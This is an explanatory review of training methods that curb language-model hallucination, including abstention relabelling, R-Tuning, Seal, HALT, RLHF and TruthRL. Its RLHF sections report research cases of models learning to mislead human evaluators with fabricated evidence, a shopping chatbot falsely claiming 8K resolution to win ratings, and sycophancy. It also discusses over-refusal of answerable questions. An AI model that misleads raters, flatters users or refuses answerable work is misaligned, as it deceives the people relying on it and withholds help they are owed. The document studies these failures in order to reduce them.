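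One experiment compared three models fine-tuned on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. The first was trained only on correct answers, and it made more errors as the test questions became less familiar. The second was trained to answer "I don't know" to unfamiliar questions, and it gave that answer more often as the test questions became less familiar. The third was trained on just as many "I don't know" answers, but they were assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones. The "I don't know" answers in the training data therefore have to be on questions that the model can't answer.

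### What later work confirmed and qualified

Each of these experiments used only one model. In *Alleviating Hallucinations from Knowledge Misalignment in Large Language Models*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) compared fine-tuning on a mix of known and unknown facts with fine-tuning on the known ones alone, using three other models: Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Nemo-12B. On four tests with short answers, removing the unknown facts improved accuracy in 11 of 12 comparisons, by up to 3.5 percentage points. Training lasted only three passes through the data, so stopping early may not always prevent the harm from unknown facts.

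Filtering was less reliable for long answers. Huang and colleagues used the popularity of the subject's Wikipedia page to decide which examples the models knew. On LongFact, a test of long factual responses, this filter improved the combined score for precision and recall in the two Mistral models but lowered it from 64.5 to 63.1 in Llama-3-8B. They suggest that filtering whole examples is too coarse, which seems right, since a long answer about a famous person can still contain obscure details.

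At least one large developer has acted on this research. According to Gekhman and colleagues, Meta chose fine-tuning examples for Llama 3 that were consistent with what the model had learned in pretraining.

### Estimating what the model knows

The usual remedy is to test the model on the training questions before fine-tuning:

1. Ask the pretrained model each question several times, with random sampling and a few solved examples in the prompt to show the format.
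2. Compare the responses with the reference answer and count how many are correct.
3. If the count reaches a chosen cut-off, keep the question and its reference answer.
4. Otherwise, replace the answer with "I don't know" or drop the question.
5. Fine-tune the model on the resulting set.

The cut-off determines how cautious the training data will be. Suppose a model is asked 1,000 questions, ten times each. It gets 300 right every time, 100 right eight or nine times (8.5 on average), 120 right five to seven times (6 on average), 180 right one to four times (2.5 on average) and 300 wrong every time. The last two columns of the table show how many questions the model would get right if it answered each one once.

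| Correct samples needed | Questions kept | Questions relabelled "I don't know" | Right answers among kept questions | Right answers among relabelled questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 700 | 300 | 502 (72%) | 0 |
| 5 | 520 | 480 | 457 (88%) | 45 |
| 8 | 400 | 600 | 385 (96%) | 117 |
| 10 | 300 | 700 | 300 (100%) | 202 |

If a developer raises the cut-off from one correct sample to ten, the number of refusals in the training data more than doubles. The developer also trains the model to refuse 202 of the 502 questions that it would have got right. For a confidence threshold of 75%, a developer would choose a cut-off of eight.

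In *Can AI Assistants Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheng, Sun and colleagues (2024) also took ten samples per question, and by default required all ten to be correct. This test is strict, because a model with a 90% chance of answering a question correctly will get all ten right only 35% of the time. Requiring only one correct answer is too generous, because a question the model has a 5% chance of answering correctly will pass 40% of the time. Taking more samples reduces this noise but requires more compute.

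A very strict cut-off can also remove useful examples. Gekhman and colleagues found that fine-tuning only on facts the model always got right gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for facts it got right with only some prompts. The less certain facts seem to teach the model to retrieve knowledge it has but doesn't reliably produce. *What Models Know, How Well They Know It* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) avoids a sharp cut-off by weighting each example. The method calculates a knowledge score from repeated samples and uses it to scale how strongly the model learns from each example. It also encourages "I don't know" responses.

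Relabelling has an advantage over dropping questions because it gives the model examples of abstaining. Gekhman and colleagues tried it on a training set in which the model didn't know half the answers. When trained on the original answers and stopped early, the model answered every test question and got 43.0% right. When "I don't know" replaced the unknown answers, it answered 58.7% of the questions and got 61.8% of those right. As a share of all questions, errors fell from 57% to 22% and correct answers from 43% to 36%. Relabelling also stopped longer training from reducing accuracy on the questions the model answered, though the model answered slightly fewer of them after longer training.

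*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) tested whether a developer could leave a model unchanged and withhold its least confident answers. The test covered two instruction-tuned models and used only questions on which they were already at least 95% confident. Withholding the least certain fifth of the answers raised accuracy by only 3 to 5.5 percentage points. The paper attributes this to instruction tuning, which it says makes models nearly certain of their answers, whether right or wrong. Restricting the test to confident answers makes the task unusually hard, but these are also the answers most likely to mislead a user.

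### R-Tuning

Zhang, Diao and colleagues introduced an early version of this remedy in *R-Tuning* (2023). They asked the pretrained model each training question once and compared its response with the reference answer. They then added "I am sure" to the reference answer if the two matched, and "I am unsure" if they didn't. Oddly, this main version still trains the model to produce facts it doesn't know, though with a warning attached. Training lasted only one pass, which probably limited the harm.

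A second version replaces the unknown answers with expressions such as "It is not known". The model trained this way declined to say where Blaine Willenborg was born, while a model with ordinary fine-tuning answered "New York". On ParaRel, a set of factual questions, LLaMA-13B answered 44% of the questions after this training and got 87% of those right. After ordinary fine-tuning, it answered all of them and got 67% right.

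Errors fell from 33% to 6% of all questions, but correct answers also fell, from 67% to 38%. The model lost about one correct answer for every error it avoided, so with an error penalty of 1 the two models scored about the same. The tradeoff was better on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional subjects, where the model avoided about two errors for each correct answer it lost.

Zhang and colleagues also tried sorting questions without reference answers. They sampled ten responses per question and marked the half of the questions with the most varied responses as uncertain. Judged by how well the trained model's confidence ranked its answers, this usually worked at least as well as checking a single response. However, if a model consistently gives the same false answer to a question, this method treats the answer as something the model knows.

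### Seal

Seal, the method in the paper by Huang and colleagues, needs no separate labelling step. It adds a special "reject" token to the model's vocabulary and changes the training target whenever the model's most likely next token isn't the one in the example. Part of the target probability then moves from the correct token to the reject token:

share moved = 0.5 × (1 − probability of correct token / probability of most likely token)

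If the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.1 and its own first choice 0.4, the share of the target moved to the reject token is 0.5 × (1 − 0.1/0.4) = 0.375, which leaves 0.625 on the correct token. The target doesn't change if the correct token is already the most likely one. Another term in the loss penalises the model for giving probability to the reject token when it could have predicted correctly.

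In the main experiments, the developer runs a search that keeps eight candidate responses at a time and marks down those in which the reject token had a high probability. The model never outputs the token itself. For Llama-3-8B, this approach raised accuracy on PopQA from 32.3% with ordinary fine-tuning to 39.0%. Gains on the other three short-answer tests ranged from 0.8 to 3.8 percentage points.

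This form of Seal reduces completeness only slightly, because the model still answers. On LongFact, Llama-3-8B's precision rose from 68.8% to 72.8% while recall hardly changed. The main drawbacks are the extra computation for the search and the remaining errors, which on PopQA still affected about 61% of all questions. Part of the gain also comes from the search and not the training. Without the search, accuracy on PopQA was 36.3%. Seal only partly reversed the loss of correct claims that fine-tuning caused in long answers. Llama-3-8B's biographies contained an average of 29.3 correct claims before any fine-tuning, 13.9 after ordinary fine-tuning and 17.7 with Seal.

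Seal can also produce refusals. In this version, the reject token stops the response, and the model writes an "I am not sure" message instead. Huang and colleagues found that this version refused more of the unknown questions than R-Tuning did and answered more of the known ones correctly.

### HALT

Refusing a whole response wastes whatever the model did know. Franzmeyer, Sravankumar and colleagues (2026), in *High Accuracy, Less Talk (HALT)*, therefore label parts of a response. The pretrained model first drafts a response to each training prompt. Other models split the draft into fragments, such as single facts or steps in a calculation, and check them against a reference. What happens next depends on the kind of response:

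- In a biography, where each fact stands alone, HALT removes the false facts and keeps the rest.
- In a calculation or program, where each step depends on the ones before, it cuts everything from the first error onwards and adds "Unsure from here".

For example, one problem asks what fraction of a rectangle is taken up by a triangle with the same base and height. In the most cautious training example, the response works out the triangle's area correctly and then stops with "Unsure from here". In the least cautious, it continues to the answer, one half. Developers control how cautious the training example is by sampling several drafts and basing it on a better or worse one.

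The researchers used the most cautious setting to train Llama-3-70B on biographies, mathematics, medicine and coding together. On average, 87% of the fragments in its answers were correct, compared with 51% after ordinary fine-tuning. Completeness, which is the number of correct fragments divided by the number a full answer needs, fell to 25%. According to the abstract, this is 53% of the level after ordinary fine-tuning, which implies that completeness was about 47% with that method.

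Keeping the correct part of a response, rather than refusing the whole response, helps most on tasks with several steps. Franzmeyer and colleagues trained Llama-3-70B with both approaches and calculated a combined score for correctness and completeness. HALT, which keeps the correct part, scored 0.68 in mathematics and 0.41 in coding, compared with 0.53 and 0.19 for whole-response refusals. HALT also made responses on these tasks more reliable than ordinary fine-tuning did, but it didn't improve the combined score, which was 0.68 in mathematics and 0.44 in coding with ordinary fine-tuning.

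A variant of HALT keeps the doubtful fragments and marks them "Uncertain". On mathematics, medicine and coding, the unmarked fragments were about as reliable as HALT's usual output, and the full responses were about as complete as those from ordinary fine-tuning. This variant seems a better choice for a programmer who can check the doubtful lines, but it relies on users noticing the marks.

The table compares each method with ordinary fine-tuning. Results are shares of all questions, except for HALT, where they are shares of the fragments needed for a full answer. I estimated the HALT figures from the reported averages. The last column gives the error penalty at which each method scores the same as ordinary fine-tuning. At higher penalties, the method scores better.

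| Method, model and test | Correct, ordinary → method | Wrong, ordinary → method | Penalty at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relabelling, PaLM 2-S, Wikidata questions | 43% → 36% | 57% → 22% | 0.19 |
| R-Tuning with replaced answers, LLaMA-13B, ParaRel | 67% → 38% | 33% → 6% | 1.02 |
| R-Tuning with replaced answers, LLaMA-13B, MMLU | 43% → 24% | 57% → 18% | 0.48 |
| Seal with search, Llama-3-8B, PopQA | 32% → 39% | 68% → 61% | None: Seal is always better |
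| HALT, Llama-3-70B, four subjects | 47% → 25% | 45% → 4% | About 0.5 |

The models and tests differ too much to rank these methods. Still, if errors have serious consequences, the large reductions in errors from relabelling and HALT matter more than Seal's gain of a few correct answers.

### Over-refusal and stale labels

Over-refusal means declining questions that the model would have answered correctly. Tests made up only of unanswerable questions can't detect it. R-Tuning led LLaMA-13B to refuse 96% of the questions in FalseQA, such as why mice can catch cats, compared with 6% after ordinary fine-tuning. But a model that refused everything would have scored 100%. A low answer rate doesn't prove over-refusal. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-7B answered only 10% of the MMLU questions in its training subjects. But its accuracy after ordinary fine-tuning was 33%, not far above the 25% expected from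 guessing, so it could answer few of the questions correctly without guessing.

*Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice* (2024) traces over-refusal to two conflicts in relabelled data. First, similar questions can receive opposite labels. With a strict cut-off, for instance, the model may learn to answer a question it got right ten times and refuse a near-identical one it got right nine times. Second, fine-tuning changes what the model can answer, but the labels stay the same.

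The R-Tuning results suggest that this second problem can be large. The pretrained LLaMA-13B got 42% of the ParaRel test questions right, so a single check would have marked the other 58% as unknown. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy to 67%, which means that at least 25% of all the test questions went from wrong to right. Some of the improvement may be better guessing, since ParaRel includes questions about people's native languages, which can often be guessed from their names. But the training questions didn't include the facts being tested, so the model could hardly have learned so many of them from fine-tuning. More likely, fine-tuning made existing knowledge easier to use, and the labels were out of date before training had finished.

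The paper's remedy is to fine-tune the model briefly, test which questions it has become better or worse at answering, and use the trend to choose the labels for the real training run. The method also accounts for how certain the model is of each response, which reduces the conflict between similar questions. Seal partly avoids outdated labels because it recalculates the reject share from the model's current predictions throughout training.

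None of this protects the model from later training. *SEAT* (2025), a paper on adding new facts to models, reports that standard fine-tuning on unrelated data can make a model invent confident answers to questions on which it used to abstain. The labels may still be accurate, but the model no longer acts on them. Developers who update a model should therefore test its abstentions again, and those who use this kind of training to prepare a model for reinforcement learning should expect its knowledge boundary to move.

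Making new labels for each model takes extra computation, but the amount need not be prohibitive. Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million responses to sort their full dataset. At ten responses per example, labeling 1,000 examples would take only 10,000, and Franzmeyer and colleagues cite evidence that about 1,000 examples can be enough to fine-tune a generally capable model. However, so few examples may not be enough to teach a model the limits of its knowledge across many subjects.

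## Training on human and interactive feedback

Supervised fine-tuning needs answers that someone has written or relabelled. In preference training, the model writes the answers itself and a judge only has to compare them. Developers can therefore penalise the false statements the model actually makes. But the training can't correct a falsehood the judge doesn't notice.

### From comparisons to a trained model

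The standard procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), has four steps:

1. Sample two responses to the same prompt from the model.
2. Ask a rater, usually a person but sometimes another model, to choose the better one.
3. Train a reward model on many such pairs to give any response a single score.
4. Use reinforcement learning to make high-scoring responses more likely.

The reward model usually starts as a copy of the fine-tuned language model, with a new last layer that outputs one number instead of next-token probabilities. Its loss for a single pair is

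loss = −log σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x) turns the gap between the scores into a probability that the rater makes that choice. A gap of 0 means 50% and a loss of 0.69. A gap of 2 means 88% and a loss of 0.13. If raters choose one kind of response over another 75% of the time, the loss is lowest at a gap of about 1.1. The scores therefore measure what raters tend to choose, and they reflect truth only as far as the raters' choices do.

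The usual algorithm for step 4 is proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which makes small updates to the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a separate reward model. It raises the probability of each chosen response relative to the rejected one, comparing both probabilities with those from a frozen copy of the starting model.

A simple calculation shows how much depends on the raters. Suppose they compare an assured answer, which has probability q of being right, with "I don't know". They notice an error with probability d, and they choose the assured answer unless they notice one. They will then choose "I don't know" with probability d(1 − q). If the reward model can't tell right answers from wrong ones either, it will give the assured answer the higher score when that probability is below one half, which means when

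q > 1 − 1/(2d)

If raters notice every error, an assured answer gets the higher score when it is more than 50% likely to be right, the same threshold as with an error penalty of 1. If they notice 80% of errors, the threshold falls to 37.5%. If they miss half of the errors or more, the assured answer gets the higher score no matter how unlikely it is to be right.

Early evidence is consistent with the idea that human feedback reduces falsehoods that raters can catch. In 2022, OpenAI reported that InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained partly on human preferences, invented content less often than GPT-3 on closed tasks, such as summarising a text in the prompt, where raters can check the output against the text. Kalai and colleagues also credit preference training with reducing conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, which raters can recognise or look up.

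The loss of calibration in OpenAI's 2023 GPT-4 report, described earlier, doesn't necessarily contradict these findings. Calibration doesn't measure how many falsehoods a model states, and the GPT-4 comparison doesn't separate the effect of the raters from the effects of the rest of post-training.

### Reward models that favor stated confidence

Preference datasets rarely contain responses that end with a confidence score, so a reward model has to generalise to evaluate them. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, tested this on RewardBench, a set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse response. They added random confidence scores to the responses, from 7 to 10 for high confidence and from 0 to 3 for low. When two responses differed only in their confidence scores, the reward models consistently gave a higher reward to the one with high confidence,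 whether the response was good or bad. When the better response had low confidence and the worse one had high confidence, the reward models chose the worse response much more often than they did without the scores.

Training against such a reward model should push stated confidence up. Leng and colleagues say ordinary PPO worsened calibration, but for Llama3-8B, expected calibration error (ECE) fell in 9 of their 12 comparisons, apparently because accuracy improved. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its ECE is its average confidence minus its accuracy. On that assumption, average confidence rose in all 12 comparisons, though usually by only about one percentage point.

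The effect was larger when a quarter of the single-turn training prompts included a request for a confidence score. The table shows results for Llama3-8B on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, without step-by-step reasoning.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 72% | 0.21 | 0.59 |
| PPO | 76% | 0.17 | 0.58 |
| PPO with confidence requests | 77% | 0.22 | 0.51 |
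| PPO-M | 77% | 0.12 | 0.56 |
| PPO-C | 77% | 0.05 | 0.58 |

With the confidence requests and an unchanged reward model, average confidence came to nearly 100%, and it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

PPO-M and PPO-C are the remedies that the paper proposes. PPO-M retrains the reward model so that high confidence raises the score of a chosen response and lowers the score of a rejected one. PPO-C keeps the old reward model, scores the answer without its confidence statement, and then adjusts the reward:

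reward = score + 2 × (score − average score) × (confidence − 0.5)

If the model states 90% confidence, an answer that scores one point above average gains 0.8 points, and an answer that scores one point below average loses 0.8 points.

Both methods reduced calibration error and had little effect on accuracy. However, AUROC stayed below 0.62 on all six tests that Llama3-8B answered without step-by-step reasoning. Neither method checks whether an answer is correct, so it isn't surprising that they did more to lower confidence than to make it distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones. Rewards for numerical confidence can depend directly on whether the answer is correct.

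### Wrong answers that persuade people

Misplaced confidence would do less harm if people could recognize it. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether paid evaluators could. In the reading task, Llama-2-7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators had the passage and three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, they had ten minutes and could run the program. They earned more money for correct judgements.

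The researchers used two reward models for the reading task. One imitated human judgements of such arguments, and the other was based on general preferences between chatbots. For programming, the reward depended on passing the two simplest tests, since evaluators mostly wrote simple tests. The models barely improved at either task, but evaluators approved their answers more often. The last column shows how often evaluators accepted wrong answers.

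| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong answers accepted, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward model | +9.4 points | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 29.6% → 47.9% |

In the reading task, the trained models fabricated more convincing evidence and gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers. Models trained on actual correctness got more answers right, and their wrong answers misled evaluators far less often.

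A failed replication casts doubt on the size of these effects. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, examined the code and found that the reward models for the reading task weren't given the passage, and the model in training was given only the beginning of it. GPT-4o, which they used as a checker, classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking enough information to answer the question. Under those conditions, training can make a model's answers more convincing without making them more accurate.

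Chandna and colleagues then repeated the training with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched to Llama 3.1 and added step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original experiment it stayed near 50%. When they kept the newer model but shortened the passages again, accuracy stayed close to chance, so the full passage accounts for much of the gain.

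It is still unclear how much ordinary preference training misleads people. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study or rerun the other two settings, although they found that the programming setup cut off about a third of the prompts. Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, because human judges in earlier work hadn't seen everything either. Even so, the two experiments suggest giving raters and reward models whatever they need to check an answer.

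### Querying a judge of validity

Raters normally compare whatever responses they receive, but in interactive learning the learner can choose what to ask about. Hanneke, Kamath and colleagues analysed this mathematically in *Actively Avoiding Nonsense in Generative Models* (2018). Their learner starts with valid examples and can submit any item to a judge, who answers only whether it is clearly invalid. The resulting model must almost never generate invalid items. It must also cover new valid examples nearly as well as the best error-free model in a given class, so in general it can't just repeat the training data.

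The number of queries a learner needs depends on whether the model it produces has to belong to a given class. Suppose each model in the class outputs 0 half of the time and its own particular number the other half. The real data are all zeros, and only one of the other numbers is valid. A learner that has to pick a model from the class must search for that number, so with a million models it may need close to a million queries, whereas a learner that can go outside the class can output 0 every time. Hanneke and colleagues prove that staying inside the class can require a number of queries that grows exponentially with the number of dimensions in the data, while a polynomial number is enough without that restriction.

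Checking the finished model also takes little work. If more than 1% of its output is invalid, a random sample of 300 items has about a 95% chance of containing at least one invalid item.

Kalai and colleagues describe the method as needing a reasonable amount of data but being computationally inefficient. The original result is a little more favorable, since the algorithm runs efficiently if another procedure can quickly find the model that best fits the valid examples while giving the known invalid ones zero probability. If the learner is allowed a small share of invalid output, the known algorithm may be slow even with such a procedure. Ordinary training of a large neural network is not guaranteed to solve this fitting problem exactly.

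The other obstacle is judging whether an answer is correct. A compiler can check whether a formula is valid in LaTeX, a typesetting language, but no such program exists for checking someone's birthday. An automatic fact-checker can judge some claims, but only as reliably as its sources allow.

### Feedback from users

Users often find out whether an answer was true only when they act on it, and they may have already rated it by then. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied what happens when the rating comes after the outcome. In their main task, a shopping chatbot could see a table of product features that the customer could not. They trained one version of the chatbot on ratings given at the end of the conversation, and another on ratings given after the rater learned whether the chosen product met the customer's requirements. To avoid making real people buy things, they had another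 language model play the customer, simulate the outcome and supply the ratings.

A chatbot trained on customers' immediate ratings learned to claim that televisions had 8K resolution when they didn't. Customer satisfaction rose during training, but the customers' results got worse. Later ratings weaken the incentive to make false claims because they depend more on the television's real features than on what the chatbot said about them.

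Liang and colleagues then tested both versions of Llama-3-8B with 200 people. Immediately after the conversation, people rated the version trained on immediate ratings 3.74 out of 5 and the other version 3.69. Once they knew the outcome, they rated the first version 2.65 and the other 3.71. The regret rate, based on whether buyers would return the product, was 64% for the first version and 23% for the other.

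The chatbot was given the product table, so most of these falsehoods were not due to ignorance. The training still seems to have had some effect beyond shopping. The average score on the hallucination tests in the TrustLLM benchmark, where higher is better, was 0.44 before training, 0.43 after training on immediate ratings and 0.50 after training on later ones.

The customers in this study rated whole conversations. Neither they nor the raters in the other experiments above flagged individual errors or corrected the chatbot over several turns, so these experiments do not show how well training on such corrections works.

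Training on human feedback may teach a model to give way whenever a user objects. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 answers right, and users object to 60% of its wrong answers and 10% of its right ones. That makes 12 justified objections and 8 mistaken ones, so a model that always gives way corrects at most 12 answers and spoils 8. If the model gets 90 answers right and users behave the same way, there are 6 justified objections and 9 mistaken ones, so always giving way spoils more answers than it corrects.

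There is evidence that human feedback encourages sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of the truth. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) summarises the research. Sharma and colleagues found that raters in preference data from Anthropic were more likely to choose responses that matched the user's beliefs. Training against a preference model sometimes made answers more agreeable and less truthful. Several other studies found that models change their position when users argue with them. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. Chandna and colleagues have doubts about the experiment by Wen's team, but they accept that optimising for user feedback has created incentives for production systems to mislead people.

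A developer who trains on users' corrections should first check them against a source. It also makes sense to include mistaken corrections in the training data, with responses that politely keep the original answer. The evaluation then needs to measure both how often the model fixes a wrong answer after a justified correction and how often it abandons a right answer after a mistaken one.

### Training against a listener

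People who don't know the answer to a question have to judge a response partly by how it sounds. Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models to sound convincing to such a listener only when they were right. A Mistral-7B model wrote ten responses to each of 10,000 trivia questions. Mistral-7B also played the listener, giving the probability that it would accept each response. The researchers instructed the listener to ignore its own knowledge and removed the answer from the response, so that it had to rely on the wording. They then compared the responses with reference answers and ranked the outcomes from best to worst:

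1. a right answer that the listener accepts, or a wrong one that it rejects
2. a right answer that the listener rejects
3. a wrong answer that the listener accepts

The researchers used pairs of responses with different ranks as training data for DPO. The training signal comes from the simulated listener and the reference answers together, and they collected it before training began.

The listener's acceptance probabilities barely separated the original Mistral-7B's right answers from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.54. Training on correctness alone raised the AUROC to 0.58, while LACIE, which includes the listener in training, raised it to 0.74. The model also went from abstaining on about 1% of questions to 25%, although the training data contained no abstentions.

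Five people then judged responses to 100 questions from the original model and the LACIE model. Leaving out questions to which they already knew the answer, these were the results:

| Model | Right, accepted | Right, rejected | Wrong, accepted | Other rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 31 | 6 | 32 | 10 |
| Mistral-7B with LACIE | 30 | 7 | 17 | 24 |

The last column is the remainder from the totals of 79 and 78, and it probably includes abstentions. Both models gave 37 right answers, so LACIE did not make the model more knowledgeable. Its benefit came from how the model expressed doubt. People accepted 41% of the responses that did not contain the right answer, compared with 76% before.

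Some of this effect carried over to TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions that was not used in training. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues report that the model's truthfulness score rose from 0.27 to 0.55, while its informativeness score fell from 0.99 to 0.90.

The test was small, with five people and fewer than 80 questions per model, and 36% of the answers that people accepted from the LACIE model were still wrong. The trained model also became more emphatic when it was right. For example, it added "Duh" to a correct answer about the month of the Pearl Harbor attack, which users might find rude. If the model's estimate of q is too high, the same emphasis will make a falsehood more convincing.

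LACIE ranks a wrong answer that the listener accepts as the worst outcome, but it doesn't specify how much worse that outcome is than the others. A developer who wants the model to answer only above a particular confidence threshold needs a reward with an explicit error penalty.

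## Rewarding correct answers and rewarding "I don't know"

In outcome-based reinforcement learning, a program or another model replaces the rater. It compares the final answer in each response with a reference answer, so the developer needs questions with known answers, such as mathematics problems. A confident tone shouldn't affect the result. But the developer still has to choose the reward for "I don't know", and it is usually the same as the reward for a wrong answer.

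### How GRPO works

PPO, the usual algorithm for training on human preferences, needs a second network, called the critic, that learns to predict the reward. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024, compares several responses to the same question instead:

1. Sample a group of responses to one question, often eight.
2. Give each response a reward.
3. Calculate each response's advantage, which measures how far its reward is above or below the group's average.
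4. Make the tokens in responses with positive advantages more likely, and those in responses with negative advantages less likely.

The standard formula for step 3 is

advantage = (reward − group's average reward) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

GRPO also limits how much one update can change a token's probability, and some developers penalize the model for moving too far from its starting version.

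Suppose a model responds to a question eight times, with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know". With 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer has an advantage of 1.73, while the wrong answers and the "I don't know" each have −0.58. If none of the eight responses is right, every reward is 0 and the model learns nothing from the question.

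This reward never reinforces abstention, and it discourages abstention whenever another response in the group is correct. Abstention is therefore likely to disappear on questions the model can sometimes answer. It may also disappear on other questions, because the same network answers all of them.

### What right-or-wrong rewards do to abstention

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, tested this on four open models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They trained the models with PPO on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, and in every prompt they instructed the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. They then tested the models on unanswerable questions. For example, one problem was to find the number erased from a list of consecutive integers, but it didn't include where the list began. A model trained in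 the usual way assumed the list had 18 numbers and answered 37.

After training, the four models refused between 0% and 16% of the questions in three sets of unanswerable questions, and nine of the twelve refusal rates were 2% or lower. The relative drop was large, but the models had not refused often to begin with. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for instance, refused 30% of one set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards.

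*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) covers a wider range of questions that call for abstention, with more than 35,000 drawn from 20 datasets. Some have no known answer, some rest on a false premise, and some leave out a necessary detail, such as the weight of a dog that needs medicine. Any response that avoids a definite answer counts as an abstention, including one that points out what is missing. A small Llama model judged the responses and was 88% accurate on a sample that people had labelled.

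Kirichenko and colleagues' best-known result is that two reasoning models abstained 24% less, on average, than the chat models they were built from. Both reasoning models were trained by supervised fine-tuning on another model's reasoning, so this isn't direct evidence about reinforcement learning. Tülu 3 provides a closer test because its developers released the model after each stage of training. Supervised fine-tuning and preference training mostly improved abstention, except on questions with missing context. Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards then reduced it. The results were consistent across the 8B and 70B versions.

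The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a problem and then gave a definite answer anyway. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models can internally recognise, to some extent, whether a problem is solvable, but fail to abstain when it isn't. When Kirichenko and colleagues raised one model's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens, it became more accurate on mathematics and science, but its abstention stayed flat or got worse. If a model already shows doubt, its developer may only need to stop penalising it for abstaining.

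Right-or-wrong rewards can lower a model's error rate if they raise accuracy by more than they reduce abstention. In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained two small models on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. They compared each model's results before and after training, both with and without retrieved documents in the prompt. With documents, Llama-3.1-8B's average abstention rate fell from 8% to almost zero, but its accuracy rose from 38% to 52%, so its error rate fell from 54% to 48%. In the other three comparisons, abstention fell by more than accuracy rose, and error rates increased by 4 to 10 percentage points.

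### Adding problems that have no answer

Shi and colleagues tried to restore refusals by replacing 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions, which OpenAI's o3-mini wrote by deleting or changing information. For these problems, a refusal earned 1 point and any answer earned 0.

With this mixture, Qwen2.5-7B refused 81% of the unanswerable word problems, compared with 1% after ordinary training. It scored 88% rather than 90% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and 47% rather than 55% on 40 harder competition problems. The smallest model hardly changed until the share of unanswerable problems in training reached 30%. At a share of 50%, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on answerable problems fell to about 45%, from 55% when training included no unanswerable ones.

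Some of the training signal was also wrong. Two of the researchers checked 300 of the altered problems and found that about 13% of o3-mini's changes had failed, for instance because the problem still had an answer. When a problem could still be solved, training rewarded the model for refusing to answer it.

The method trains a model to recognise faulty questions, but it doesn't discourage guessing on sound ones. If a question has an answer that the model can't find, a wrong answer and "I don't know" both still earn 0.

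### Three-way rewards

Wei, Yang and colleagues propose TruthRL, which uses GRPO with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for an error. In the example with two right answers, five wrong ones and one "I don't know", the average reward is now −0.375. The advantages are 1.60 for the right answers, 0.44 for the "I don't know" and −0.73 for the wrong answers, so abstaining becomes more likely. With five right answers and two wrong ones, the advantage of the "I don't know" would be −0.44. Abstaining is reinforced whenever the group contains more wrong answers than right ones, which corresponds to the 50% threshold for an error penalty of 1.

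The table shows averages over the four test sets. TruthRL does better at error penalties above the one in the last column.

| Model | Before training: correct / wrong | Right-or-wrong reward: correct / wrong | TruthRL: correct / wrong | Penalty at which they tie |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32% / 53% | 37% / 63% | 31% / 21% | 0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B with documents | 38% / 54% | 52% / 48% | 44% / 19% | 0.27 |
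| Qwen2.5-7B | 23% / 61% | 29% / 71% | 19% / 13% | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B with documents | 39% / 47% | 48% / 50% | 38% / 15% | 0.29 |

The right-or-wrong reward always produced the most correct answers. But a user would prefer those models only if they considered an error less than a third as bad as a correct answer is good. On CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly, Llama-3.1-8B trained with TruthRL abstained 84.5% of the time, while the same model trained with the right-or-wrong reward got nearly all of them wrong.

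Wei, Yang and colleagues also tried giving extra credit for abstaining on questions the model didn't know. Before training, they sampled 256 responses to each training question and counted the question as unknown if every response was wrong. With the three-way reward, the extra credit made the results slightly worse. They think this is because the labels went out of date during training, as they can in supervised fine-tuning. Plain GRPO avoids the problem by sampling new responses throughout training.

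A developer can also change the reward for abstaining. If a correct answer earns 1, an error −1 and an abstention r, answering is worth 2q − 1 on average, so it pays when

q > (1 + r)/2

Wei, Yang and colleagues compared three values of r using Llama-3.1-8B with documents on CRAG. The last two columns are scores per hundred questions.

| Reward for abstaining (r) | Threshold | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Score at λ = 1 | Score at λ = 3 |
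|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% | 30.8 | −23.0 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% | 37.2 | −1.6 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% | 34.7 | 3.1 |

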